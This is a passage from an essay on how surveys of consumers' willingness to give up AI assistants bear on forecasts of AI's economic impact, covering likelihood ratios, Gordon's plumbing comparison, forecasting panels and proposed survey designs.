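She should also count each survey once. The $124.50 mean and the $172 billion total come from the same answers, and the July total of $183 billion was mostly predictable from the March one. Treating the three as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 1.2, would wrongly raise her probability from 20% to 30%.

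It helps to decide in advance which results would count as evidence. *What AI is actually worth*, an April 2026 post by the blogger stevenc81, named three things to watch: the share of ChatGPT users who pay, the prices businesses accept when they renew software with AI features, and the next Stanford survey. If the survey's mean valuation kept climbing, the gains to consumers were durable, whereas if it flattened or fell, the earlier growth was partly due to novelty. The mean fell slightly in July, but that could be because new users were less keen, so the result was likely whether or not the gains were durable. Surveying the March respondents again would have been a better test.

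Valuations can't do much to settle arguments about transformation. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A high valuation is some evidence that AI is good and getting better, but most of these experts already expect that. The average economist in the study gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

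The likelihoods are the hard part, and an AI may not be a reliable source for them. P(*E* | *T*) is a conditional forecast, which has the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### Plumbing and ChatGPT

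A low valuation doesn't prove that a technology matters little. It's easy to make this mistake with the survey median, since half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, but the best-known examples of this mistake involve indoor plumbing.

The economist Robert Gordon used to ask audiences whether they would rather keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or keep the newer inventions too but lose the plumbing. According to the Bush Center, a policy institute in Texas, people laughed because the answer was so obvious. Gordon included the question in a paper arguing that innovation was faltering. DeBoer's essay *The Indoor Plumbing Test* proposed a similar comparison as a check on hype about technology products, and he later applied it to ChatGPT in an article for The Free Press. He was confident that his readers would rather give up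 the chatbot than risk cholera and typhoid.

He is surely right about that, and it's a good reply to anyone who thinks ChatGPT already matters more than plumbing. But it is a poor guide to what AI will do later, because nearly everyone would rank a 2026 chatbot below a toilet whether or not AI goes on to transform the economy. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

Answers to such questions also change over time. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, recalls no longer being sure by 2005 which to choose, and probably leaning towards the internet over plumbing, even if the internet never improved from its state at the time. By 2010 Gwern was sure of choosing the internet. Gwern also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who in 2013 described farmers in Yunnan who all had mobile phones but no running water or toilets at home. Kelly concluded that they had chosen phones over toilets. However, if an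 individual farmer could buy a phone but not a water main, owning a phone may not show that preference.

The test also shows why one person's price can leave out most of a technology's effect. If one household gave up plumbing while the rest of its city kept it, that household would have a miserable year but would probably not catch cholera, because its neighbours' sewage would still go into the sewers. Much of plumbing's benefit to public health came from nearly everyone having it, and no household's price for giving it up alone would include that benefit.

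Corrections that shrink the AI total need checking too. stevenc81 cuts the $172 billion to about $25 billion, mostly by dividing it by seven, which gives $24 billion. Seven is the average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay across many kinds of goods. stevenc81 then says that substitutes such as Google Search and Wikipedia probably halve the value again. But respondents would keep those substitutes, so their answers should already allow for them. Halving would also leave about $12 billion, not the $25 billion in the conclusion. The post also compares the $25 billion with AI revenue of $80 to $100 billion a year, but much of that revenue comes from businesses, and the survey doesn't count their gains from AI.

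### Large totals

The opposite mistake is to treat a big number as proof of transformation. futureproof.work's *Revolutionizing Everyday Life*, a marketing blog post, presents the $172 billion under a title about AI's "transformative impact" on American consumers. A 2025 newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson makes a milder version of this mistake in its subtitle, which describes AI as making life "better and more productive". Consumer surplus is evidence that AI makes life better, but the claim about productivity needs evidence about output.

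Any popular product will have a large total. If 115 million people would each want $20 to go a month without something, the total is about $28 billion a year. Few people would compare Facebook to the industrial revolution, yet its total in 2017, worked out roughly the way Brynjolfsson and colleagues work out AI's, was more than twice AI's in March 2026.

### What forecasting panels have asked

At least one panel has forecast the valuation itself. Between June 16 and July 7, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) to forecast the mean willingness to accept among American adult chatbot users. The median answer for 2026 was about $450 a month, or 3.6 times the $124.50 from March.

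Much of this large disagreement may come from the cap. With a $500 cap, a mean of $450 would require users to refuse, on average, 90% of offers up to $500. With a cap of about $3,300, the curve fitted to the March answers would already give a mean of $450. The institute notes that its own survey offered larger sums and that the estimates aren't directly comparable. It also compares the $450, about $5,400 a year, with older values of $17,530 for search engines and $8,414 for email. Those older values are medians, and the March median for AI was $138 a year.

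The panel expected the mean to reach $1,500 a month by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters who gave high estimates thought a growing group of heavy users would value AI enormously, while those who gave low estimates thought new users would pull the mean down. So the panel expected valuations to provide some information about AI progress by 2030, but a survey that caps answers at $500 could not record a mean of $1,500.

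In most scenarios, the same forecasters expected global life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 now to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, on a scale from 0 to 10. They may think AI will become hard to give up but won't make people much happier. They also pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic barely moved this measure, so it may not register large changes of any kind.

Other questions from the institute measure transformation more directly. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Forecast yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 were 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on society by 2040 and the length of task that AI can complete, as measured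 by the evaluation group METR. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI's effect on AI research itself.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, appears to have no question on AI's consumer surplus. In its question *What will be the real world GDP* (2020), 52 forecasters predicted the size of the world economy in the year someone deploys artificial general intelligence. Their median answer was about $165 trillion. This figure is hard to interpret because ordinary growth alone would make the economy larger if deployment came later.

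### Better questions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that future work use longer periods, checks against real behaviour and broader measures that include spillovers. Five changes to the survey question would cover much of this.

To test whether multiplying a monthly value by twelve gives the right yearly value, a survey could ask a random half of its sample, "Would you go without all AI assistants for the next twelve months in exchange for $600? You would not be able to use any of them, but you would keep AI summaries in search results." The other half would see an offer of $50 for one month. If the same share accepts each offer, and the same holds at other sums, then multiplying by twelve is right.

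A survey could ask about everyone in a group giving up AI assistants together: "Would you accept $30 if everyone in your seminar group, including you, went without AI assistants for the next week? The others will receive enough to make up for their loss." Some people should instead be asked whether they would pay for the group to stop, so that the value can be negative.

To make the choice real, the survey could say, "We will pick one in every 20 people and carry out their choice. Your answer cannot change the amount we offer, so it is best to choose what you would really want." *PRISM-X* explained its bids in a similar way and then tested participants with questions about two invented bidders. The same kind of test would work here.

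An employer or research group could be asked, "Suppose your group had done last year's work without any AI tools, while other groups kept theirs. How many more months would it have taken?" A second version would take AI away from the other groups too, to separate the gain in research speed from the advantage over rivals.

Research matters most for long-run growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) that many innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. The effect lasts much longer for general purpose technologies, which are useful across the economy, and for inventions that make it easier to invent other things.

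The closest existing question is in an OpenAI survey that asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of these, 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). A question about last year's work would be easier to check than one about an imaginary discovery, because the group has records of that work.

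A survey could ask users whether they would accept $20 a month to keep today's AI tools for the next five years but never use a newer one, while everyone else got the new models. Their answers would measure how much they expect to gain from further progress, which the usual question leaves out. Users may guess badly, though, and their answers wouldn't include benefits they would get anyway, such as medicines that other people discovered with the newer models.

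Collis ends a set of slides on measuring welfare by calling for a dashboard of metrics instead of a single number. A dashboard for forecasters might look like this.

| Forecast | Indicators to follow | What a new valuation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of adults who use AI daily, weekly or never, by age group | Some evidence on whether people who try AI will keep using it |
| Subscription revenue | Card payments, cancellations, plan prices, company accounts | Little, because most of the value comes from free access |
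| Consumer welfare | Median and mean valuations with a fixed cap, experiments with real choices, studies of time use such as that by Blank and colleagues | A direct but uncertain estimate |
| GDP growth | Revised output and productivity figures, hours worked, business investment | Very little, because GDP leaves out most free use |
| Transformative change | Total factor productivity growth, employment, the length of task AI can complete, the speed of research, death rates from major diseases | Almost nothing, unless the median rises sharply in an unchanged survey |
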